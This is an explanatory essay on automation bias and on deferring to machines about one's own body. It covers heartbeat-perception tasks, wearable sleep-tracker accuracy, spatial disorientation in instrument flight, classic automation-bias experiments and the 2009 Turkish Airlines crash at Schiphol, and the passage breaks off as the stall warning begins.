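# Automation bias and deference to machines about one's own body and mind

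## Bodily signals, machine readings and automation bias

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information, so that the machine's errors become the user's. Researchers first studied it in people who work with automated equipment, such as pilots. It now also matters for judgements about one's own body and mind, because watches, rings, phone apps and AI models give people readings of how they slept, how recovered they are, whether they may be ill and sometimes what they feel. These readings range from a raw heart rate to a sentence of advice.

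For example, a runner wakes up feeling rested, but the app for the watch she wore overnight shows a sleep score of 58 out of 100 and a note about too little deep sleep. She cancels the hard session she had planned for the evening, and by eleven that morning she feels tired. After a year of such mornings, she opens the app before asking herself how she feels.

Several distinct things happened to her, though they are easy to lump together. She had a sensation, and then saw a reading that conflicted with it. She acted on the reading, her sensation drifted towards it, and over the year her habit of noticing how she felt may have faded. The story doesn't show whether the score was right. She may have slept badly without knowing it, and whether she was wise to defer depends largely on which source is more accurate for what is being judged.

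### Sensing the body from inside

Interoception is the sensing and interpretation of signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat, breath, hunger and fatigue. Interoceptive accuracy is how well a person's reports of those signals match measurements. Interoceptive attention is how much a person notices the signals, whether or not they report them accurately. Confidence is how accurate a person believes their reports are. Someone who worries about his heart may attend to it all day, feel sure of what he notices and still be wrong about how fast it beats.

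Attention is the hardest of these to test, and researchers mostly have to ask people about it. In *Interoceptive attention and mood in daily life*, Poerio, Klabunde and colleagues (2024) sent 107 volunteers ten text messages a day for five or seven days, asking about their attention to 21 bodily signals. The volunteers were paying attention to those signals roughly 20% of the time, compared with 83% for sounds. They paid more attention to their bodies when they were tired or in a worse mood, perhaps only because an uncomfortable body is hard to ignore. Their answers in the moment agreed with a questionnaire about habitual attention, but not with one about how accurately they thought they perceived bodily signals.

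Accuracy needs something to compare the report with. The heartbeat is convenient because an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, gives an exact count. In the heartbeat counting task a person sits still and silently counts beats over intervals of, typically, 25, 35 and 45 seconds, without touching the pulse. The score for each interval is

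1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

and the experimenter averages the intervals. Suppose the ECG records 50 beats in 45 seconds. Someone who clearly felt 25 of them, and reports 25, scores 0.50. Someone who felt none, but knows that a heart beats about once a second, can count off 45 seconds and score 0.90. The average among the students whom Ferentzi, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy*, tested was 0.70, so the guesser would look gifted.

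Real participants seem to do something like this. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* found that counting scores were linked to people's estimates of their own heart rate under the task's original instructions, but found no such link when participants had to count only beats they explicitly felt.

*Popular psychology task fails to link heartbeat perception with anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 *Royal Society Open Science* study in which Evgeny Parfenov, Elizaveta Baranova and Niall Duncan gave 79 healthy adults the heartbeat counting task under strict instructions, along with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and alexithymia (difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions). Counting scores had no meaningful association with any of the three. The researchers also pooled 78 experiments from 70 articles. Depression and alexithymia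 again showed no association, and a very weak link with anxiety appeared only in experiments that used the older, looser instructions. The median experiment had a statistical power of six or seven percent, so it would have detected an effect of that size about one time in fifteen, barely above the usual 5% false-positive rate. Desmedt and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heartbeat Counting Task performance relate to theoretically-relevant mental health outcomes?*, had already found no association with the same three traits across 133 studies with 11,524 participants.

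Duncan concludes only that this task is no use for studying the connection between bodily sensing and mental health, not that bodily sensing is irrelevant to mental health. A missing correlation does not prove that the task is useless, because the task might measure heartbeat perception well and heartbeat perception might have little to do with anxiety. The guessing problem seems a better reason to distrust the task.

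In heartbeat discrimination tasks, also called detection tasks, the participant hears tones that a computer times to each heartbeat, and judges whether the tones and heartbeats coincide. In the common two-choice version, "synchronous" tones come about 200 milliseconds after the R wave, the ECG spike that precedes each contraction, and "asynchronous" tones come about 500 milliseconds after it. Both series match the participant's heart rate, so knowing that rate doesn't help them guess the answer.

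But people feel the beat at different moments. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, analysed data from a newer task in which participants turn a dial until the tones seem to match their heartbeat. Of 381 people, 55 were consistent enough to count as feeling it, and 43 of those settled on a steady delay. Between 53.5% and 97.7% of the 43 chose a delay that fitted neither of the standard series in the two-choice task, depending on how finely people are assumed to time a heartbeat. The two-choice task could class all of these people as unable to feel their hearts. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because about 19 of 381 people would pass the consistency cut-off if everyone responded at random, and the delays of people who passed by chance would be scattered.

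Who counts as good at sensing their heartbeat also depends on the task. Ferentzi and colleagues gave 73 students the counting task, a discrimination task with six delays, and a newer counting test designed to separate sensitivity from a readiness to report beats. The pass rates were 27%, 29% and 12%, and only one student passed all three. Confidence is more consistent across tasks than accuracy. Among the 103 participants in *Exploring the role of interoception in anxious traits and symptoms*, accuracy on a counting task and a detection task correlated at −0.02, while confidence on the two tasks correlated at 0.54. People seem to bring the same general opinion of how well they sense their bodies to each test, regardless of how they perform.

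Questionnaires record that opinion directly. A common one is the Multidimensional Assessment of Interoceptive Awareness (MAIA). Its second version, described in *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization*, has 37 statements, each rated from 0 (never) to 5 (always). The statements form eight scales: noticing, not distracting oneself from discomfort, not worrying about it, regulating attention, awareness of emotion in the body, self-regulation, listening to the body, and trust. The last two, with items such as "I trust my body sensations", are closest to what a device might displace. The items in some scales are only loosely consistent with one another. In a sample of hospital patients with depression, *Reduced Trust in Bodily Sensations Predicts Suicidal Ideation in Hospitalized Patients* reports a reliability of 0.58 for the noticing scale, where 1 would mean perfectly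 consistent items. A high MAIA score is also no evidence of accuracy, since Ferentzi and colleagues found no relation between MAIA scores and performance on any of their three heartbeat tasks.

So no available test could establish how far the runner's feeling of being rested could be trusted. The heartbeat tasks also test people at rest in a quiet room, and someone who is good at feeling their pulse may not be good at judging fatigue or how well they slept.

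### From sensor to score

The score on her watch has a longer history than it appears to have, and error can enter at every step.

A wrist-worn device's readings begin with two sensors. An accelerometer registers movement by measuring acceleration along three axes. An optical sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes with each pulse of blood. This optical method, called photoplethysmography, detects the pulse at the wrist, and devices use the pulse rate as a stand-in for heart rate. Movement, skin pigmentation, tissue thickness, stray light and temperature can all disturb the optical measurement.

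Software must then find the pulses in the optical signal and discard stretches that movement has spoiled. A single missed pulse turns two normal intervals into one of double length. This hardly changes the average heart rate over several minutes, but it can badly distort heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats), which many scores depend on.

A watch infers wakefulness and sleep stages from movement and pulse, and a person lying awake without moving looks much like a sleeper in those signals. The laboratory standard, polysomnography, records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, and a technician classifies each 30-second stretch of the night as wake or a stage of sleep.

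Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, had 62 adults wear two to four trackers each during a night of polysomnography. Every device detected more than 90% of sleep but only 29% to 52% of wakefulness. On average, Garmin Vivosmart 4 wearers were awake for 42 minutes after first falling asleep, but the device recorded 4 minutes. The Fitbit Sense overestimated total sleep by only 6 minutes on average, but its expected error for an individual night ranged from about 125 minutes too little to 137 minutes too much. The study covered one night in a laboratory and mostly men, some with suspected sleep apnoea, so the exact figures may not hold for other wearers.

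Sleep stages are even harder for wearables to identify. Schyvens and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifications agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Their six devices ranged from 0.21 to 0.53, and the Apple Watch Series 8 scored highest. An earlier comparison, summarised in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, found a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 for the same watch, so results for even a single model vary with the sample and the method. Rings may be better at detecting wakefulness. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a review, reports that the third-generation Oura Ring correctly identified about 94% of sleep and 73% to 75% of wake, but was only 53% accurate for sleep stages.

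The usual mistake, then, is to overestimate how long people slept, which would tend to raise the runner's score. Her score of 58 more probably came from the estimate of deep sleep, or from the maker's final step of combining several estimates into one number.

Cailbhe Doherty, a sports scientist who reviewed such composite scores, describes their weaknesses in UCD's *How trustworthy is your fitness tracker score?* (2025). Most companies do not disclose how they weight the inputs. A bad night often lowers heart rate variability the next day, and many scores deduct points for both, which counts one event twice. Some deduct points for yesterday's exercise even when the wearer's heart appears fully recovered. Most compare today with a personal baseline, which one maker builds from 7 days and another from 28. Companies can also calculate the same input differently. Garmin takes resting heart rate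 as the lowest half-hour average of the day, while Polar averages a four-hour window early in the night.

Scores for "readiness" or "recovery" are harder to check than total sleep time. Polysomnography can show that a watch got sleep time wrong, but no laboratory test measures readiness, so nobody can measure a readiness score's error in the same way. If an AI model then turns the score into advice, the earlier errors remain and the wording adds an interpretation.

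According to NUS Medicine's *World Sleep Society recommendations on wearable sleep trackers aim to empower consumers* (2025), World Sleep Society experts advise people to follow the timing and regularity of their sleep, which they can act on, and not to obsess over nightly amounts of deep or REM sleep (the stage with rapid eye movements).

### Relying too much and too little

A wrong reading does harm only if someone relies on it. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice although other available information contradicts it. The runner makes one if she follows a wrong score even though she feels rested, went to bed early and had an easy run the day before. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A man with aching limbs and the start of a fever makes this error if he trains because his recovery score is green.

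Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and concluded that it arises when people do several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use the term differently in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking complacency to missing advice and automation bias to wrong advice. A person can check a system as often as its reliability warrants and still miss something, so it is clearer to call the miss an "omission error" and keep "complacency" for checking too little.

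Deference is appropriate when the source is more likely to be right, given the costs of error, and only then. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question a device is right nine times in ten, the wearer's own sense is right six times in ten, and their errors are independent. Only the device is right in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4), and only the wearer is right in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). When they disagree, the device is therefore right six times in seven. Following it is usually a good policy, and one bad outcome does not show bias. But one error in seven is far too many when a mistake could be serious, such as when the device gives the all-clear to a wearer who has chest pain.

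People can also rely on automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning the neglect of aids that would have helped. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, noted that operators often do both. False alarms are one cause of disuse. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes how air traffic controllers may come to disregard a collision alert if it often goes off for nothing and sounds like the other alarms. Someone who has dismissed several false heart rhythm warnings from a wearable device could also dismiss a correct one.

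### Three separate claims

Writers on wearables and AI often say that people are "losing touch with their bodies". That phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One claim, about decisions, is that people follow a machine's wrong advice. To test it, an experimenter needs readings known to be wrong, other information that could have revealed the errors, and a comparison group that decides without the machine. The runner who cancels her session while still feeling perfectly fresh fits only this claim.

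A reading may also change what people feel. Experimenters test this with false feedback, giving people a deliberately wrong reading and checking whether their sensations change to match. But they mostly rely on people's own reports, and a person who says "I'm tired" after seeing a low score may feel tired or may have deferred to the score in choosing the words. A reading can also make a person feel worse without changing their decision to train.

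The third claim is that relying on a device for months or years weakens attention to the body. A sound test would compare how well people notice bodily signals before and after that period, with the device out of reach. Some writers call the underlying habit somatic offloading, which means handing a device the work of detecting, interpreting or regulating bodily states. A tracker may also have the opposite effect and make people notice their bodies more, even anxiously, as in orthosomnia, a proposed name (not an official diagnosis) for a preoccupation with perfecting tracked sleep. The faults of the heartbeat tasks matter most for this claim, because a drop in counting scores after a year with a watch might reflect worse guessing about heart rate rather than a loss of attention.

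## Instrument flight, where the body's signals mislead

Whether the runner was wise to follow her watch depended on which source was more accurate. That is often hard to determine for sleep, but much easier for a pilot in cloud. Without a view of the ground or the horizon, nobody can reliably feel whether an aircraft is turning, climbing or flying level, but the instruments show this well enough to fly by. Pilots call the resulting false sense of position or motion relative to the Earth "spatial disorientation".

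### What the inner ear senses

Each inner ear contains three fluid-filled loops, the semicircular canals, which lie roughly at right angles to one another so that they can detect rotation in any direction. When the head starts to turn, the canal turns with it and the fluid lags behind. The fluid pushes against a flexible membrane, the cupula, and bends the hair cells in it, which signal rotation to the brain.

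If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up with the canal wall, the cupula springs back and the signal fades, although the aircraft is still turning. When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving, bends the cupula the other way and produces a feeling of turning in the opposite direction. Stott (2013) explains in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* that this system tracks ordinary head movements accurately because they are short. An aircraft can turn for minutes, which is long enough for the signal to fade.

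Slow rotation may never register at all. For accelerations lasting less than ten seconds, people in the laboratory notice a rotation only if

angular acceleration × duration > 2.5° per second

so what matters is how fast they end up rotating. An aircraft that rolls at a steady 2° per second stays below that threshold, and after 23 seconds its wings are tilted by more than 45°. Stott expects the threshold in flight to be much higher, particularly when the pilot is distracted.

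The body can sense tilt from gravity on the ground, but not reliably in flight. The otolith organs, also in the inner ear, contain tiny crystals resting on a bed of hair cells. When the head tilts, the crystals shift and bend the hairs. Speeding up or slowing down shifts the crystals in the same way, so the otoliths produce the same signal for tilt and acceleration.

In a properly flown turn, lift tilts with the aircraft, so the seat pushes up along the pilot's spine just as it does in level flight. Only the strength of the push changes. If the aircraft holds its altitude, the push equals the pilot's normal weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which is about 6% more than normal at 20° of bank. Few people would notice that increase, and airline passengers routinely sit through banked turns that feel level.

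Forward acceleration produces a different error. If an aircraft accelerates at a fifth of the strength of gravity, the total force on the pilot tips backwards by about 11° (the angle whose tangent is 0.2), and the nose feels too high by the same amount. A pilot taking off on a dark night may push the nose down to correct this. The aircraft then accelerates harder, the pilot still feels it climbing, and it can fly into the ground just beyond the runway. Investigators were already finding accidents like this during the Second World War.

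Stott objects to blaming all this on defects of the inner ear. Accelerometers in the same seat would give the same wrong indication. Even though birds evolved to fly, a hooded falcon won't take off, and London's pigeons stayed on the ground during the smogs of the 1950s. The objection seems right, and it strengthens the case for instruments, because a pilot with a perfect sense of balance would be fooled too. A traditional artificial horizon shows whether the aircraft is level. It relies mainly on a gyroscope, which holds its orientation while the aircraft moves around it.

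### The leans and the graveyard spiral

The most common illusion in flight is the leans. A pilot drifts into a turn too gently to notice, then levels the wings briskly. The canals register only the second movement, so the level aircraft feels banked the other way, and the pilot may lean to one side to feel upright. The pilot's handbook of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives this explanation. Kim and Kirollos (2026), in *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft*, attribute the same false sensation to the otoliths, which they think adapt to the long bank and then produce an aftereffect. In the surveys of four air forces that they compiled, 41% to 92% of respondents had experienced the leans.

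Reading the instruments does not make the leans go away. According to Stott, the feeling can persist for as long as the instruments are the pilot's only guide, but it vanishes as soon as the pilot has a clear view outside. Trained pilots follow the instruments and fly correctly even while they feel tilted, and they seldom come to harm.

The graveyard spiral also begins with an unnoticed turn, but it is far more dangerous. A gust or a slight imbalance lowers one wing. Lift now points partly sideways, so less of it holds the aircraft up, the nose drops and the speed builds. The pilot sees the airspeed rising or the altitude falling but feels no turn, and so pulls back on the controls to raise the nose, which would be the right response in a straight descent.

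Pulling back on the controls increases the lift, but in a bank the lift is tilted. With lift L and bank angle φ, L cos φ holds the aircraft up and L sin φ pulls it around the turn. At 60° of bank, each extra unit of lift adds 0.50 units upwards and 0.87 sideways. The turn tightens, the nose drops further, the speed rises, and the pilot pulls harder. Levelling the wings first would break the cycle, but a pilot who starts to level them may feel the aircraft banking the other way and roll back into the original turn.

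A pilot who dives out of the bottom of a cloud may still be in danger, because pulling up abruptly can overload the aircraft. In *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954) estimated the load in such a pull-up, in multiples of gravity, as the square of the ratio of entry speed to stalling speed. For a Beechcraft Bonanza, a single-engine light aircraft, diving at 200 miles an hour with a stalling speed of 65, that is about nine times gravity, which exceeds the aircraft's ultimate limit of 6.6.

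### The 180-degree turn experiment

A foundation linked to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) paid for the study by Bryan and colleagues at the University of Illinois. The foundation wanted a short course that would teach an ordinary private pilot to turn around and get out of cloud.

The experimenters recruited 20 volunteers aged 19 to 60 who had no experience of instrument flying, even simulated, and had never flown a Bonanza alone. Amber windows and blue goggles together blocked the view outside. The experimenters also covered the artificial horizon, the directional gyro (which shows heading) and the rate-of-climb indicator, leaving a turn indicator, an airspeed indicator, an altimeter and a magnetic compass.

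On the first flight, each pilot tried to fly straight and level until the aircraft reached what the experimenters called an "incipient dangerous" condition. This meant a stall, a bank of more than 45°, a speed above normal fast cruise, or an obvious and prolonged loss of altitude or direction. Nineteen pilots entered a graveyard spiral. The twentieth pulled the nose up so steeply that the instructor had to step in before the aircraft stalled. The pilots lasted 178 seconds on average. Seven lasted 65 seconds or less, two of them only 20, while four lasted at least six minutes.

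The mean later became famous as "178 seconds to live". AOPA's *The lost lessons of ‘178 seconds to live’* traces the phrase to a 1993 magazine article that counted down the last moments of a fictional pilot. Safety bulletins and websites repeated it, and in 2009 AOPA's safety institute made a video with a heartbeat and a running timer.

The experiment measured the time until the aircraft met one of the danger criteria, not survival time, and a bank slightly over 45° is recoverable. The figure was also a baseline, taken before any training, in an unfamiliar aircraft with its most helpful instruments covered. Cloud is still dangerous for untrained pilots. In the spirals, the instructor recovered only once the aircraft reached 185 miles an hour, and Bryan and colleagues concluded that such pilots would survive a first real encounter only "by mere chance".

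The course that followed had four teaching sessions, each with about 40 minutes of flying, and two pilots needed a fifth. The pilots learned a checklist:

1. Take both hands off the control wheel.
2. Lower the landing gear, which slows the aircraft.
3. Reduce power.
4. Set the trim, which governs the speed the aircraft settles at, to a mark made beforehand.
5. Set the propeller and engine power to hold altitude.

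Throughout, the pilots kept the needle of the turn indicator centred with the rudder pedals. Then they read the compass, made a gentle turn back the way they had come and, if necessary, descended slowly. Letting go of the wheel was psychologically the hardest step, but it prevented them from acting on false sensations, and the aircraft's own stability did much to keep it steady.

In the final test each pilot made three attempts, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded. In the one failure, the pilot forgot to reset the power and sank steadily until the instructor spoke up about 100 feet above the ground. Bryan and colleagues then invited the pilots to try any method they thought might be better. Two put their hands back on the wheel to smooth out the aircraft's pitching, but their mistimed corrections made it worse, and both soon let go.

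No comparison group practised for the same time without the checklist, and the pilots knew when the test was coming. They also had an instructor beside them, so panic had little effect. The bulletin warns that the skill might be gone in six months. Still, a change from no successes among 20 pilots to 59 in 60 attempts is hard to attribute to greater familiarity with the aircraft.

### Reading an instrument correctly

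The untrained pilots had the same four instruments as the trained pilots, but they did not know which to watch or how each behaved.

Bryan and colleagues describe a second common accident, the "roller coaster", in which pilots do rely on their instruments but lose control because of how they use them. In cloud they fix on the airspeed indicator and the altimeter, the two they know best from flying in clear weather. Both lag behind what the aircraft is doing, because an aircraft has momentum. A pilot who wants 120 miles an hour and sees 110 lowers the nose, sees little change and lowers it again. By the time the needle reaches 120, the aircraft is diving and still gaining speed, so she pulls up too hard and overshoots. The climbs and dives grow more violent, and the instruments can indicate that the aircraft is at the top of a climb when it is already diving. The aircraft usually breaks up.

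The compass also gives false readings in turns. In the Midwest, pilots had to stop a turn to north when the compass was still 30° short, and a turn to south when it was 30° past. In a steep bank the compass could be wrong by up to 180°. The instructors therefore taught pilots to take several readings in steady flight before acting on any, and not to "chase the compass".

Pilots can misread even the artificial horizon. Kim and Kirollos describe pilots who confuse the aircraft symbol with the horizon symbol and roll the wrong way. Between 23% and 37% of respondents in the four air forces had made a roll-reversal error of some kind. So "trust the instruments" is good advice only for people who know what the instruments measure, how quickly they respond and when they go wrong.

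### The accident record

In the FAA report *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents*, Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues (2025) searched US accident records for fixed-wing general aviation, which covers flying outside the airlines and the military. They found 367 fatal accidents involving disorientation between 2003 and 2021, 7.4% of all fatal general aviation accidents. In 161 of them, a pilot who meant to fly by sight flew into conditions that required instruments, and 127 of those pilots had no instrument rating (the qualification for flying in cloud).

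Including non-fatal accidents brought the total to 390, of which 94% were fatal, compared with 19% of general aviation accidents overall. The search method may inflate the 94%, because it found only reports containing the words "spatial disorientation", and investigators may use that term more readily when the pilot is dead and cannot offer another account. The search found only 23 non-fatal accidents. If it missed another 100, the fatality rate would be 75%. The figure also leaves out every pilot who became disoriented and recovered without an accident, so it is not the chance of dying once disoriented.

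Better autopilots and weather displays have not solved the problem. Air Facts' *Why are spatial disorientation accidents on the rise?* (2025) compares the first and last four years of the same data. Fatal disorientation accidents rose from about 17 to 24 a year, while all fatal general aviation accidents fell by a third. Some of the rise could reflect a change in how investigators write their reports. But an instrument also helps only if the pilot looks at it, and a disoriented pilot often doesn't realise there is a reason to. In the UK military accidents that Stott discusses, half of those involving disorientation also involved distraction, and in 85% the pilot still had not recognised the disorientation when the crash became inevitable.

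In January 2026 the FAA issued voluntary guidance, *Spatial Disorientation (SD) Training for Pilots*, that recommends classroom, simulator and in-flight training on disorientation. It follows a safety recommendation made after a fatal helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, in 2020. The guidance advises disoriented pilots to trust their instruments over their senses, cross-check several instruments, and use the autopilot, if there is one, to gain time. There is little evidence that such training prevents accidents. Kim and Kirollos found that pilots rate it highly, but only one of the programmes they reviewed, run by the Polish Air Force, had a research-based evaluation.

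### Why the case for deference is clear

The case for following the instruments is much stronger than the case for any particular training. The timing and direction of the body's errors are predictable from physics and physiology, so a pilot has grounds for overruling a strong sensation before anything has gone wrong. This applies only to flight without a reliable outside view. When the horizon is visible, the eyes usually correct the inner ear, and Bryan and colleagues warn that even a slight outside cue is enough to let a pilot control the aircraft.

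Pilots can also check the instruments against one another. The airspeed indicator and altimeter work from air pressure, the turn indicator from a gyroscope and the compass from the Earth's magnetic field, so a single fault is unlikely to make them all wrong in the same way. Not all cockpit automation can be checked this way, and pilots have had accidents because they trusted automation that was wrong.

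Pilots also get feedback quickly. During training, the Illinois instructors had pilots lift their goggles when the turn indicator showed a turn but they felt level, and the pilots could see at once that the aircraft was banked. The runner has no comparable way to check her sleep score in the morning.

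## How reliance on automation produces errors

An altimeter shows the aircraft's height, and the pilot decides what to do about it. Other cockpit systems monitor the instruments for the pilot, announce problems, recommend an action or carry it out. These systems are usually right, and in the 1990s psychologists began to study what people do in the rare cases when the systems are wrong.

### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

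*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates did a computer simulation of some of the work of flying an airliner. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each.

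Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions. Of the 39 people in that analysis, one followed none of the false instructions and nine followed all six.

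The students thought the aid was fallible and, if anything, underrated it, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka's text describes this correlation the other way round, but the figures in her table are clear.) Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors.

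In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The "co-pilots" in the pairs also had multiplication problems to do, so they couldn't watch the gauges all the time, but real co-pilots can't either.

Professionals made similar errors. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported an experiment in which airline pilots flying a simulator received a false message about an engine fire. Pilots shut the engine down even though its other indications were normal. When explaining the decision later, some remembered supporting signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. This is a problem for any study that relies on people's accounts of what they noticed, including in their own bodies, because the machine's conclusion may have influenced those accounts.

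### More right answers, worse failures

Despite the new errors, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. Skitka's averages can be split by type of event:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
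| 6 with a false instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other figures. It is so high presumably because there was little to get wrong without a false instruction.

Students using the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses than students working alone on the events it handled properly, and about 6.2 fewer on the twelve where it failed. Their accuracy on those twelve was 47%, compared with 99% for students working alone. An evaluator would recommend the aid based only on the total but remove it based only on the failures.

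Which of them is right depends on how often the aid fails and how harmful the errors are. Assuming people kept behaving the same way, the aid's advantage would disappear if it failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, or if mistakes made when it fails were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary mistakes. They could easily be that harmful in a cockpit, where the aid may fail on the event that matters most.

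### Three routes to a commission error

The students may have obeyed a false instruction because they didn't check it, or because they checked it, noticed the conflicting evidence and followed the machine anyway. They may also have looked straight at the evidence without taking it in.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tried to tell these apart. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm went off, the student had to find the fault and order the right repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer could log which readings each student had opened before deciding.

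Fourteen students diagnosed faults without help. The other 42 had an aid that proposed diagnoses, and the experimenters told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault.

Only seven of those 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, as people do when information conflicts, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

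In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what they had seen. Of the eleven who had accepted it, six had not checked everything. Four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, and three of them said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

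So outright discounting of the evidence seems rare, at least in this task, although 11 people are too few to give reliable proportions. It is also hard to be sure that the four never took in the readings. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a standard nitrogen flow, so the three students may have seen the true value and then remembered the expected one, much as the pilots remembered signs of a fire. The interval was very short, and the unhurried clicking fits inattention better, but the experiment can't rule out such a memory error.

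These routes to error call for different remedies. Telling people to check their readings helps those who don't, but it does little for someone who already opens every reading and no longer pays attention to what it shows.

### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats automation bias and complacency as overlapping results of a shift of attention away from what the machine already covers. In this model, the person, the situation and the automation together determine how far attention shifts. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure them.

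Manzey and colleagues describe how the shift could develop through two feedback loops. In the first, each time the aid is right, the person trusts it more and checking seems less worthwhile. They check a little less, nothing bad happens, and the saved effort reinforces the habit. In the second, a visible failure lowers trust and leads the person to check more, and this effect is much stronger.

Their second experiment supports the claim about failures. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start of the session. The students who had seen the early failure also went on to open 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others, even as their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered.

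The evidence that people gradually become careless is weaker. When the automation first gave a wrong diagnosis, six of 22 students followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did after 20. If correct diagnoses had made students more careless during the session, more of them should have followed the wrong one after 20 than after five. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate a gradual effect, though a few hours in a laboratory may be too short to show one that takes months.

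The aid's reliability also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares reliance on AI among US military cadets and the general public, cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera. They found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. The 2026 paper concludes that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison does not fully support this, because the two kinds of aid differ in predictability as well as average accuracy. People can also make fewer errors overall with a more accurate aid, even if they follow a larger share of its mistakes. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases and users follow 80% of its mistakes, they make 0.8 errors per 100 cases. If it is wrong ten times in 100 and they follow 40% of its mistakes, they make four.

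Workload explains only part of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, notes that researchers have also found the bias in people with a single task, and that the effect of time pressure is unsettled. How hard it is to check the automation may matter as much as how many other tasks a person has. In the first life-support experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings when checking a fault required two, but completed only 91% of the necessary steps when they also had to intervene in the system to confirm the diagnosis.

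People can neglect bodily evidence in the same way. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made many more correct decisions when an automated aid identified the ice correctly. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Bodily sensations are a poor guide to whether the wings are level in cloud, but in this experiment they provided useful evidence.

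### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 arriving from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

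The fault began in the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. It gave a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was still far up. The altimeter did not flag the reading as an error, so no fault warning appeared and the aircraft's systems kept using the reading. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed, used that altimeter. The autopilot, which was steering, used the right altimeter, which was working.

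Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway at a point that left it above the normal descent path, so it had to descend and slow down to reach the path. As the crew started the descent from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The crew would have expected idle thrust at that moment anyway, so nothing looked wrong.

The thrust stayed at idle even after the aircraft had slowed enough, and at about 750 feet the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path, which slowed the aircraft further. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. The crew were going through the landing checklist, and the third pilot, who was there to catch anything the others overlooked, was passing a message to the cabin crew. Twenty-four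 seconds after the speed first dropped too low, at about 460 feet, the control column began to shake to warn of an imminent stall.

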